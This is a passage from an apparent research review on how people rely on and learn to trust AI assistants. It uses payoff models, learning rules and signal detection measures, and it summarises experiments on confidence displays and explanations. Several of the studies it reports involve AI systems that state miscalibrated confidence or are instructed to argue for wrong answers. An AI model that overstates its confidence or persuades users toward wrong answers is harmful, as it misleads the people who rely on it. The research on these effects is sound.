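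Zhu and colleagues let the default depend on how far a proposal departs from what the user already has. A small patch to a program is easy to inspect, but a sweeping rewrite that might be better takes too long to evaluate, so the user leans towards rejecting it. In one of their illustrations, a proposal's value grows in proportion to its distance from the current version, while the burden of evaluating it grows with the square of that distance. A proposal at distance 1 has a 62% chance of acceptance, and one at distance 3 has an 18% chance despite having three times the value. In their model, a user may therefore reject a good proposal because it is hard to evaluate. They tested the model only on simulated users who behaved as it assumes, so it is still unknown whether people behave this way.

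Their default leans towards rejection because the user has a draft to fall back on. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question may have no fallback, and then accepting the answer is easiest. The default seems to depend on the situation at least as much as on the person, so a default fitted to data from programmers reviewing code could have the wrong sign for people asking about tax.

### The price of checking

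The translator has a third option, which is to check the answer by looking up the rule or asking a tax adviser. Let k be the cost of checking, in the same units as the payoffs, and suppose that a check always reveals whether the answer is right. She then claims the deduction if it is and leaves it out if it isn't. Her expected payoffs are

- (1+β)v − β for accepting straight away
- 0 for declining
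- v − k for checking

Checking beats accepting when β(1 − v) is greater than k, because a check saves her the loss β on the share of answers that are wrong. Checking beats declining when v is greater than k.

At v = 0.89, β(1 − v) is 0.32, so the translator checks only if it costs her less than €32. At the true accuracy of 70%, checking is better than accepting up to a cost of €90, but above €70 declining is better than either. She therefore accepts answers she should check when checking costs between €32 and €70, and answers she should decline when it costs more. If an adviser charges €50, she expects €57 from claiming at once and €39 from asking first, so she claims. On average, claiming actually loses her €20, while asking first would gain her €20.

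The condition is stricter if checks are unreliable. A check that catches only half of the wrong answers, and never rejects a right one, saves half as much as a perfect check, so it must cost less than €16 to be better than accepting the answer unchecked. Asking the assistant whether it is sure takes almost no effort, but may catch very few wrong answers.

With noise, at λ = 2 and a checking cost of €50, the logit rule predicts that the translator accepts 49% of the time, checks 35% and declines 16%. If she knew the accuracy was 70%, she would accept 21%, check 47% and decline 32%. Luce's assumption implies that if the adviser went on holiday, she would divide the cases she used to check between accepting and declining in the same ratio as the rest. This is hard to believe, because she probably wanted to check the answers she doubted, and would decline a larger share of them.

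#### Mazes, explanations and bonuses

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh costs and benefits in roughly this way. Across five experiments, 731 participants judged which of four exits a maze led to, with an AI's suggestion to help them. In most of the experiments the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people working alone had scored in pilots. The suggestions came without confidence statements, and participants got no feedback after a training phase. The researchers measured over-reliance in the everyday sense, as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

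Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the AI's exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could catch the mistake. This made checking easier, so the explanation should have helped most where checking was otherwise hard. As expected, in the first experiment the path reduced over-reliance in large mazes (coefficient 1.74, 95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) but made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. If the coefficient is in log-odds, as its size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a large maze were nearly six times higher without the path.

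The format of the explanation mattered too. Some participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. For another group, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 members, and each saw just a few wrong suggestions.

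Another experiment changed the benefit of checking. In it, 114 people solved large mazes, earning 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a successful check raises the expected bonus by 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus (coefficient 0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46). This is better evidence for the theory than the effect of maze size, because the bonus changed neither the mazes nor the AI. In a larger maze, checking takes longer, but people also have more reason to doubt their own answer, and either could make them follow the AI.

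The result also changes how to judge people who followed a wrong suggestion. Someone who values a minute of searching at 5 cents has no financial reason to check for an expected gain of 0.2 cents, so by the rational benchmark she isn't over-relying. Money was evidently not the only motive, though. The first experiment offered no bonus, yet people still used the highlighted path in large mazes, and a few participants said they enjoyed the task.

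The last experiment measured how much participants valued saving effort. They chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The computer adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which they valued the two options equally. In medium-sized mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions, or roughly 2 cents per maze. The method measures how much an explanation reduces k in the same units as the payoffs, so the result can be used in the checking condition.

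The mazes were an unusually favourable case, because a wrong path visibly crossed a wall and the explanation was always faithful to the AI's answer. A language model that gives the translator a wrong answer about tax law may support it with a fluent explanation that has no visible mistake. Reading the explanation takes time and does little to help her judge the answer, so she still has to find the rule to check it properly. A link to the relevant paragraph of the tax code would be more like the highlighted path, if the paragraph is short and settles the question.

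## How feedback changes the response

Suppose the translator claims the deduction and the tax office immediately rejects it. She will probably take the assistant's next statement of 90% confidence less seriously. Models usually represent this change as learning from surprise, so the less she expected an outcome, the more it changes her response.

### One step of learning

Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The user's error is g − v, the difference between the outcome and her perceived accuracy. In the learning rule that Li and Steyvers use, this error moves both baseline trust and confidence sensitivity:

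$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \eta\,(g - v)$$

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(g - v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rate η determines the step size. The update rule is a form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning. It also has a statistical justification. Suppose the user's penalty is −ln(v) when the AI is right and −ln(1 − v) when it is wrong. The slope of this penalty with respect to the log-odds of v is v − g. A change in b shifts those log-odds by the same amount, and a change in w shifts them by ln(c/(1−c)) times as much. The rule therefore moves both parameters in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

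The translator starts with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, and reads 90% as 89%. The answer is wrong, so her error is −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18, b falls by 0.16 to 0.44. Since the log-odds of 90% are 2.20, w falls by 0.35 to 0.34. She now reads 90% as 76%, and her expected gain from claiming a deduction falls from 0.57 to 0.06. At λ = 2, her probability of accepting falls from 76% to 53%.

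A right answer would have raised her reading only from 89% to 90%, because she expected it. After the wrong answer, she needs five right answers in a row at 90% to get back to 89%.

The same error changes how she reads other figures. Her reading of a stated 70% falls from 77% to 67%, which seems reasonable, but her reading of a stated 10% rises from 29% to 43%. It is hard to see why a confident mistake should make her trust the assistant's low-confidence answers more. The model predicts this because it uses a straight line, and a lower w brings her readings of high and low figures closer together.

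With a constant learning rate, her estimate also never settles. Suppose she has correctly learned that the AI's "90%" means 70%. One more right answer raises her estimate to 76%, just above her threshold, and one more wrong answer lowers it to 53%. A user who kept count of right and wrong answers would adjust her estimate less as her record grew.

### Fifty rounds with four kinds of AI

In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the AI answered a question about which colour had more dots in a one-second animation. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so watching the animation did not help participants judge the AI's answer.

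Each of the 200 participants worked with one of four AIs. The typical confidence figures below are medians calculated from the experiment's design.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants correct, rounds 1–10 | Participants correct, rounds 41–50 | Baseline trust, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% | 0.61 to 0.27 |
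| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% | 0.62 to −1.9 |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% | 0.57 to 2.5 |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% | 0.60 to 0.45 |

Baseline trust moved in the direction that corrected each AI's bias. Confidence sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to 2.7–2.9 with the first three AIs and fell from 0.59 to −1.2 with the reversed one.

The reversed AI was the hardest to learn. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of its users had an accuracy of 60% or lower, compared with fewer than 15% of the other participants. These non-learners ended with a sensitivity of about zero, so they had stopped believing the AI's confidence but had not discovered that they could use it in reverse. The successful learners reached a sensitivity of −2.15. In the fitted model, learners changed their sensitivity about 30 times faster than non-learners after the AI was wrong. This describes the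 difference between the groups more than it explains it, because the learning rates are estimated from the same judgements used to divide people into the groups.

The full model gives each person four learning rates, with separate rates for each parameter after right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed more after wrong answers (0.46, against 0.29 after right ones), while sensitivity changed almost only after right answers (0.55, against 0.05). At these rates, in the translator's case, the one wrong answer would lower her reading of 90% to 82% instead of 76%. With the underconfident AI, the pattern was reversed. Li and Steyvers conclude that people give priority to the most informative errors. But someone using a new AI doesn't yet know which errors will be informative, so she can't choose her learning rates to suit it. A designer can't use rates fitted after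 the fact to predict how people will respond to a new assistant.

The model matched participants' judgements in 75% of rounds on average, where chance would give 50%. Chance is a weak baseline here because people learned the task so well. In the last ten rounds, a simple model in which everyone used the best cutoff would have matched well over 80% of judgements for three of the four AIs.

#### Why people learned so fast

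Participants got immediate feedback after every judgement, whether or not they had trusted the AI. The AI was right half the time, so they saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. Its confidence was informative enough that someone who used it perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time.

One can calculate from the design that the overconfident AI was right about 1% of the time when it stated 60% confidence, about a quarter of the time at 70%, about 95% at 80%, and practically always at 90%. A participant could therefore do almost perfectly, without learning any probabilities, by rejecting every answer stated at 70% or below and accepting every answer stated at 80% or above. The translator has no such cutoff, because her assistant states the same 90% for right and wrong answers.

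### Slower learning, and beliefs that carry over

People learn more slowly when they have to estimate an AI's accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks of ten questions each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures, and it did not state its confidence. For each question, participants chose whether to let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

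The researchers compared these estimates with Bayesian updating. A belief can be treated as a record of n imagined earlier answers, and each real outcome then moves it by

$$\frac{g - m}{n + t}$$

where m is the belief before the outcome and t is the number of outcomes so far. If a person starts at 70% with a belief worth ten answers, one wrong answer should lower it by 0.7/11, or 6.4 points. To find n, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

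Participants moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as the Bayesian calculation required, so the person in the example would drop by about 3.3 points. Part of the shortfall may come from measurement error. The Bayesian steps were calculated from noisy answers to hypothetical questions, and noise in a predictor usually makes its estimated effect too small. The strictest analysis used fewer than half of the 7,200 trials because many participants' hypothetical answers failed its checks, but looser checks gave nearly the same result.

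If the translator learned at half the earlier rate, one rejected claim would lower her reading of 90% to 84%, still well above her threshold. Slow learning protects her from overreacting to bad luck, but she also makes more losing claims before she stops.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A person whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher, or four in a simpler analysis. The assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted people's starting beliefs when the analysis left out the beliefs they had reported, so some of the carry-over comes from experience and not only from a trusting temperament. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. The assistant was the same in each task, so someone who knows nothing else about its travel planning could reasonably learn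 something from how well it did on grammar. They could still give that evidence too much weight, but the experiment has no benchmark for how much is right.

### Confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an informative assistant makes a few very confident mistakes. Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, winning or losing the amount they bet.

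In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time. It stated confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right, and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The study calls this AI calibrated, but it was underconfident in the sense used here, because its stated confidence averaged 57% and every answer it gave with confidence above 55% was right. In a second group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with stated confidence of 70% or more. In a third, it answered them correctly with stated confidence of 40% or less.

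The confident errors lowered bets by about 1.4 cents. In a follow-up that varied the number of such errors, people who had seen five were still betting less after question 40 than people who had seen none, an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8 cents. Yet they had learned again to tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the other group, with 90% of their judgements correct compared with 92%.

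Under the learning rule, each right answer at high confidence should raise b and w again, so the gap in bets should have narrowed, but it didn't. In the trivia game of Zhou and colleagues, the errors Marvin made with confident phrases also had lasting effects. Participants may have concluded that the AI could mislead them again, which is sensible when nobody has told them that the problem is fixed.

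Because participants could bet on the AI being wrong, the bets are also not quite a measure of trust in it. Someone who completely distrusted its answers could still bet the full 10 cents. Low bets mean people were unsure of their own ability to judge whether the AI was right. They were also more cautious than they needed to be, because with equal gains and losses, betting the maximum earns the most on average whenever a judgement is more likely right than wrong.

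Underconfident right answers from the AI reduced participants' earnings nearly as much as confident errors did. After question 15, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for the group shown five confident errors and 4.2 cents for the group shown five underconfident right answers. A developer who made an assistant hedge more to protect users' trust could therefore lose much of the intended benefit.

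Distrust spread to other topics. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. If the translator's assistant confidently gets a tax rule wrong, she may trust its translations less too.

### Trust as a hidden state

In the learning rule, trust changes a little after every outcome. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume instead that a user is in one of a few states of trust and sometimes jumps from one to another. Their hidden Markov model has three parts:

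- the probability that a user starts in each state, given her background and the first task
- the probability of moving between states, given the task, the stakes and the last outcome
- the probability of accepting the AI's answer in each state

Nobody observes the state directly, so the model infers it from what the user accepts and rejects. Her overall probability of accepting is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_k P(\text{state } k)\,P(\text{accept}\mid \text{state } k)$$

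Such a model can describe a lasting loss of trust. Suppose a confident error puts the translator in a low-trust state, and each later correct answer gives her a 10% chance of leaving it. After ten correct answers in a row, she still has a 35% chance of being in that state, whereas the learning rule brought her back to her old reading after five.

The model was fitted to decisions by 245 people, who each judged whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. The AI stated no confidence, and participants saw the correct answer after each decision. The version with three states fitted best. The model predicted individual decisions better than logistic regression, two machine-learning methods and a cost-benefit model with a logit choice rule.

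The researchers take this as support for treating reliance as partly emotional, but the hidden-state model may have performed better because it had more information. The cost-benefit model estimated the AI's accuracy only from its past results, while the hidden-state model also used the details of each case and the user's background.

The states are also hard to interpret as trust. In the high state, people who had accepted the AI's last answer were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if it had been right than if it had been wrong, as one would expect. But in the low state, people who had accepted a right answer were 19 points more likely to stay there than people who had accepted a wrong one. The labels reflect how often people in each state accept the AI's answers, and the low state may include people who reject them for reasons other than distrust, such as confidence in their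 own judgement.

### Mistakes a person would not make

People react more strongly to some wrong answers than to others given at the same stated confidence, a difference this report has left out so far. For example, they react more strongly when an AI mislabels a sentence that any reader would find easy. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) explain this by what they call human projection, people's assumption that what is difficult for humans is also difficult for an AI.

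Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be strong or weak. She expects a strong one to get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak one to get 80% and 20% right. If the assistant fails an easy question, the probability that it is weak rises to 91% (odds of 20 to 2). If it fails a hard one, the probability rises only to 67% (odds of 80 to 40). Success on a hard question likewise tells her more than success on an easy one. This reasoning works well for people, but it misleads her if the AI's errors have little to do with what people find difficult.

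The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, against 67% for people, and how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would fail it. Nevertheless, the 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. They also lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem, and raised them more after it solved a hard one. That model is long out of date, but the same expectations can mislead users of any AI whose errors differ from human ones.

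Projection also affected behaviour outside the laboratory. Parents saw real answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some reflected a misunderstanding a person might have, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. Others made no sense from a human point of view. Trust fell 75% more after the second kind of answer, and 39% of participants then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after the first kind.

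In the learning rule, η should therefore depend on how easy the question looks to the user. If the assistant gets the tax rate wrong, the translator may trust it much less, while a mistake about an obscure exemption may hardly change her trust. Neither reaction is a good guide to the share of answers given with 90% confidence that are right.

### Late, missing and one-sided outcomes

People may not learn at all if they don't see outcomes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a language model adviser. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and in the fifth it always argued against the participant.

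In their first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. That 61% is high for an adviser that had been wrong all four times, although each student had been unsure about the last question. Jones and colleagues report that, across their experiments, people with feedback followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people gained nothing from experience. Kovach and colleagues also gave no feedback in their age-guessing experiment and found no overall learning.

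When outcomes come late, the user also has to remember how confident the assistant said it was. If the tax office writes to the translator a year after her claim, she may recall that the assistant was wrong but not that it had stated 90%. She can then lower her baseline trust, but she can't tell how to change her confidence sensitivity. If she asks two such questions a month, by then she has accepted about 18 more answers and lost about €360 on average.

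People can easily mistake an answer that hasn't been challenged for a correct one. Suppose she has claimed 100 deductions based on answers the assistant gave with 90% confidence. Thirty of the answers were wrong, but the office has objected to only 15 so far and will object to the other 15 later. If she counts every claim without an objection as right, the assistant's accuracy looks like 85%, which is well above her threshold.

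#### Outcomes only for accepted answers

Unless she checks, the translator learns only about the answers she accepts, because the tax office doesn't contact her about deductions she never claimed. This makes excessive trust easier to correct than excessive distrust. If she trusts the assistant too much, she keeps accepting its answers and sees its errors, but if she trusts it too little, she stops accepting them and misses the evidence that would have changed her mind.

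Suppose the assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its first two 90% answers happen to be wrong. Under the learning rule, her reading of 90% falls to 59%. At λ = 2 she accepts 22% of such answers, so she still gets evidence that can correct her reading. At λ = 10 she accepts about one in 500, so she has effectively given up on an assistant whose 90% answers would gain her €60 each on average. Noisy choices help here because they sometimes make her try an option she has wrongly dismissed.

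Out of 100 answers that the assistant states at 90% confidence, the informed user from the first section accepts 63 right ones and 7 wrong ones. She sees outcomes only for the answers she accepts, and 90% of those are right. The assistant therefore looks perfectly calibrated to her because she has filtered out most of its errors. If she then stops filtering and accepts every answer, her gain of €4,200 per hundred answers becomes a loss of €2,000.

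People who see results only for the option they chose can also keep a mistaken idea of what an AI is good at. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned each of 60 mathematics problems to a person or an AI and saw only whether their choice succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a chatbot's manner, compared with 15% when the experiment presented it as a black box.

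Both groups saw outcomes only for their own choices, so the difference between them comes from the presentation. But this limited feedback may help explain why so many people were still wrong after 60 rounds. Someone who always gives the easy problems to the AI sees it succeed two times out of three and has little reason to find out that a person would have done better.

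## Whether showing confidence reduces over-reliance

If people follow an AI too readily, an obvious remedy is to show them how confident it is in each answer. To test this, researchers need a measure of over-reliance. The easiest one to collect is how often people's final answers match the AI's, but this includes answers they would have given without the AI, and frequent agreement is appropriate if the AI is very accurate.

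Counting mistakes can also give a misleading measure of over-reliance. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts nine of its ten wrong answers and overrules eight of its right ones. She makes more mistakes by accepting than by overruling, which looks like over-reliance. Yet she gets 83 questions right and would have got 90 by accepting every answer. Guo and colleagues point out the same contradiction in published experiments. People do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too little, but most of their lost accuracy comes from accepting its wrong answers.

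### Two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues measure reliance only on cases where the AI's answer differs from the one the user would have given alone. Their benchmark is a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the user's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. Let R be the benchmark's payoff and B the user's. A third quantity, R_m, is the best payoff anyone could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the user does. To calculate it, the researchers rank the cases by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the user's, then follow the AI from the top of the list until they reach the user's number of acceptances. The user's shortfall then splits in two:

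$$R - B = \underbrace{(R - R_m)}_{\text{reliance loss}} + \underbrace{(R_m - B)}_{\text{discrimination loss}}$$

Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it on the wrong occasions.

This example uses the 100 answers that the translator's assistant states with 90% confidence, and assumes that she would claim nothing without the AI. A rational decision-maker with the same knowledge of tax law as the informed user from the first section accepts the same 70 answers as that user and gains €4,200.

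| User | Answers accepted | Result | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed user | 70 | €4,200 | €0 | €0 |
| Random picker | 70 | −€1,400 | €0 | €5,600 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | −€2,000 | €6,200 | €0 |
| Declines everything | 0 | €0 | €4,200 | €0 |

The random picker and the user who accepts everything lose similar amounts for different reasons, but how a loss is split between those reasons depends on what information the benchmark is given. If the random picker knows no tax law, all 100 answers look the same to her, and a benchmark given only her information would decline them all. Her whole loss of €1,400 then counts as reliance loss. A researcher using this benchmark would conclude that she should be more cautious, while one whose benchmark has enough information to tell the answers apart would conclude that she needs help doing so.

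The same problem arises with real data, because researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly alike when every case is a different text or photograph. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the observed outcomes as the true probabilities, so their benchmark is in effect the performance of someone who knows the right answer to each question. This overstates what any person could achieve, and probably overstates discrimination loss too. They report that another version of the analysis, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

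One of the re-analysed experiments, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used questions from a law-school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. In the re-analysis, people followed the AI more often than the benchmark did, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Another experiment, by Lai and Tan, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the benchmark did only marginally better than always following the AI, so the experiment could hardly have shown any benefit from combining human and AI judgement.

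### Criterion and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes, makes a similar split without needing payoffs. Let H be the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the shares of right and wrong answers that a user accepts. With z converting a rate into a position on the standard normal curve,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \tau = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

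Discrimination, d′, is 0 for someone who guesses. The acceptance criterion, τ, is positive for a user who tends to reject answers and negative for one who tends to accept them. (Most papers call the criterion c, but here c stands for stated confidence.) The informed user, who accepts 90% of correct answers and 23% of wrong ones, has a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of −0.3. The random picker, who accepts 70% of both, has a d′ of 0 and a criterion of −0.5.

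Moving the criterion raises or lowers the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers together. Suppose a user of the translator's assistant has a d′ of 0.5 and a criterion of −0.5. She accepts 77% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and roughly breaks even. Her best criterion is +0.5, at which she accepts 40% of the right answers and 23% of the wrong ones and gains about €770 per hundred answers. More caution can't raise her gain beyond that, because her discrimination limits it. With a d′ of 2 and the best criterion, she would gain about €4,500.

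*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can miss a change in the user's criterion, which is how much evidence they require. Two investigators using different systems may identify the same suspect even though one system has shifted its user's criterion. The difference appears only in the pattern of their errors over many cases.

### What a confidence figure can add

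An assistant that states 90% confidence for every answer doesn't help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so the figure can only change their criterion for accepting answers. If its developer recalibrated it to state 70%, its actual accuracy, a translator who believed this figure would decline all 100 answers and avoid losing €2,000. She would no longer over-rely on the assistant, but she would be no better at telling which of its answers were right.

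Stated confidence can improve discrimination only if the AI states higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. Developers can often correct calibration after training by rescaling the confidence figures, but improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training.

Their model shows how much sensitivity is worth. It assumes that the log-odds of stated confidence follow normal curves for right and wrong answers, with means d standard deviations apart. The user knows what each figure means and follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. If she is right with probability h alone and the AI with probability p overall, she ends up right with probability

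$$h\left[p\,\Phi(r)+(1-p)\,\Phi(r+d)\right]+p\left[1-\Phi(r)\right], \qquad r=\frac{L(h)-L(p)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and L(x) the log-odds of x. The first term covers the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the second covers the AI's right answers that she follows.

A user who is right 65% of the time alone would reach 83% with an AI that is right 70% of the time and has a d of 2. She would reach 80% with a more accurate AI that is right 80% of the time but has a d of only 0.5. If she were right only half the time alone, she would do better with the more accurate AI (80% against 78%), because her own judgment helps little when the other AI's confidence is low.

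These are upper limits, because real users don't know exactly what each figure means. Li and Steyvers also tested the prediction on 110 people, who judged which colour of dot appeared most often in a short animation, with help from AIs that differed in accuracy and sensitivity. People made better decisions when the AI's sensitivity was higher, as the model predicts.

### Better-aimed trust without better decisions

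An early test, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), showed people an AI's confidence as the number of times out of ten that it would be right. The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups. People trusted the AI's predictions more when its confidence was above 80% and less when it was below 60%, so the figures helped them decide when to trust it. But showing confidence did not improve the accuracy of the decisions people made with the AI.

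Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that showing confidence raises accuracy only if people know things that can make up for the AI's errors. Simple arithmetic supports this, since a user who overrules a calibrated AI at 55% confidence gains only if she is right more than 55% of the time on those cases. If the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for her, she is right to distrust it there, but her own answers are no better. The experiment averaged nine people per group, so it could also have missed a modest gain.

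### Three classifiers, with and without confidence

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) directly compared showing AI confidence with hiding it in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*. Their 135 participants did the photograph-sorting task of Tejeda and colleagues, answering first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers. About half saw shading that indicated the classifier's confidence in each category, and the rest saw only its top choice.

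| Classifier | Change in odds of a right final answer when confidence is shown | Change in odds of switching from the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as accurate | no significant change | +41% |
| More accurate | +14% | −30% |

The most encouraging result is for the best classifier, where participants switched less often but got more images right. If people simply followed a more accurate AI less often, their accuracy would normally fall, so this result suggests that the confidence display helped participants choose when to switch.

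With the worst classifier, the display made people switch answers more often and perform worse. That classifier's confidence was also the most poorly calibrated of the three, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of low accuracy from that of misleading confidence. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which the other condition hid, so some of the extra switching may have been to those. The regressions apparently adjust for image difficulty but not for differences between people, and each group had only 20 to 24 people, so the effects are probably less certain than the reported intervals suggest.

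### Confidence that fits the answer, and confidence that does not

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

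In the study, a single answer counts as calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it is right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight calibrated puzzles. On the seven miscalibrated puzzles, it raised accuracy by 2 points, which could be due to chance. The AI expressed medium confidence on the other five puzzles.

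The contrast is almost automatic if people respond to confidence at all, because anyone who follows confident answers and ignores hesitant ones will do well on puzzles where the confident answers are right and badly where they are wrong. Elsewhere in this literature, calibration is a property of many answers together, and every participant saw the same mixture of eight puzzles with fitting confidence labels and seven with misleading ones. Overall, the labels were therefore of little use for judging which answers were right. The experiment also had no condition without confidence, so it cannot show whether displaying confidence reduced over-reliance. Each puzzle always came with the same advice in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the contrast.

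The experiment does show how much a confidence label affects whether people follow advice. For people who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, Fregosi and colleagues calculate an odds ratio, where values above 1 mean that more people gave up their answer than kept it. The ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice came with low confidence and 0.46 when it came with high confidence, so most people kept their right answer even when the AI was confident. For people who started with a wrong answer and received right advice, the corresponding ratio of ignoring the advice to following it was about 0.5 when the advice was confident and about 6 when it was hesitant. Because the AI was nearly twice as accurate as its users, low confidence in right advice apparently did more harm than high confidence in wrong advice. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful (2.48 against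 1.87 on a four-point scale), while calibration changed the rating by only 0.12.

### Following more without choosing better

A display can raise accuracy while leaving discrimination unchanged. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data, some saw explanations, and some saw both. The AI did not state its confidence, but two matching verdicts could work much like a statement of high confidence.

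With the overall verdict alone, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With separate verdicts and explanations, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) rose from 0.31 to 0.38, while their criterion moved from −0.31 to −0.56, meaning they became more willing to accept advice of either kind. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because most of the advice was right, but they would have reached 75% by always following it. They over-relied more in the everyday sense of following wrong advice, but still relied on the AI too little by a benchmark based only on its accuracy and theirs.

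The separate verdicts affected people's decisions only when they matched. Seeing them match raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overruled from 37.5% to 25%. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts matched, and participants received no feedback that would have shown them this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people take agreement as a sign that advice is right, even without a reason to, but not that they would fail to use a signal that did distinguish right advice from wrong.

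### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people are bad at judging advice, one alternative is to give them none. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examine a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure by pairing people's unaided judgements from ten existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and criminal rearrest. They compared the results with what people had decided with AI advice.

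The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three were all from the hotel-review experiment, where people alone were barely better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

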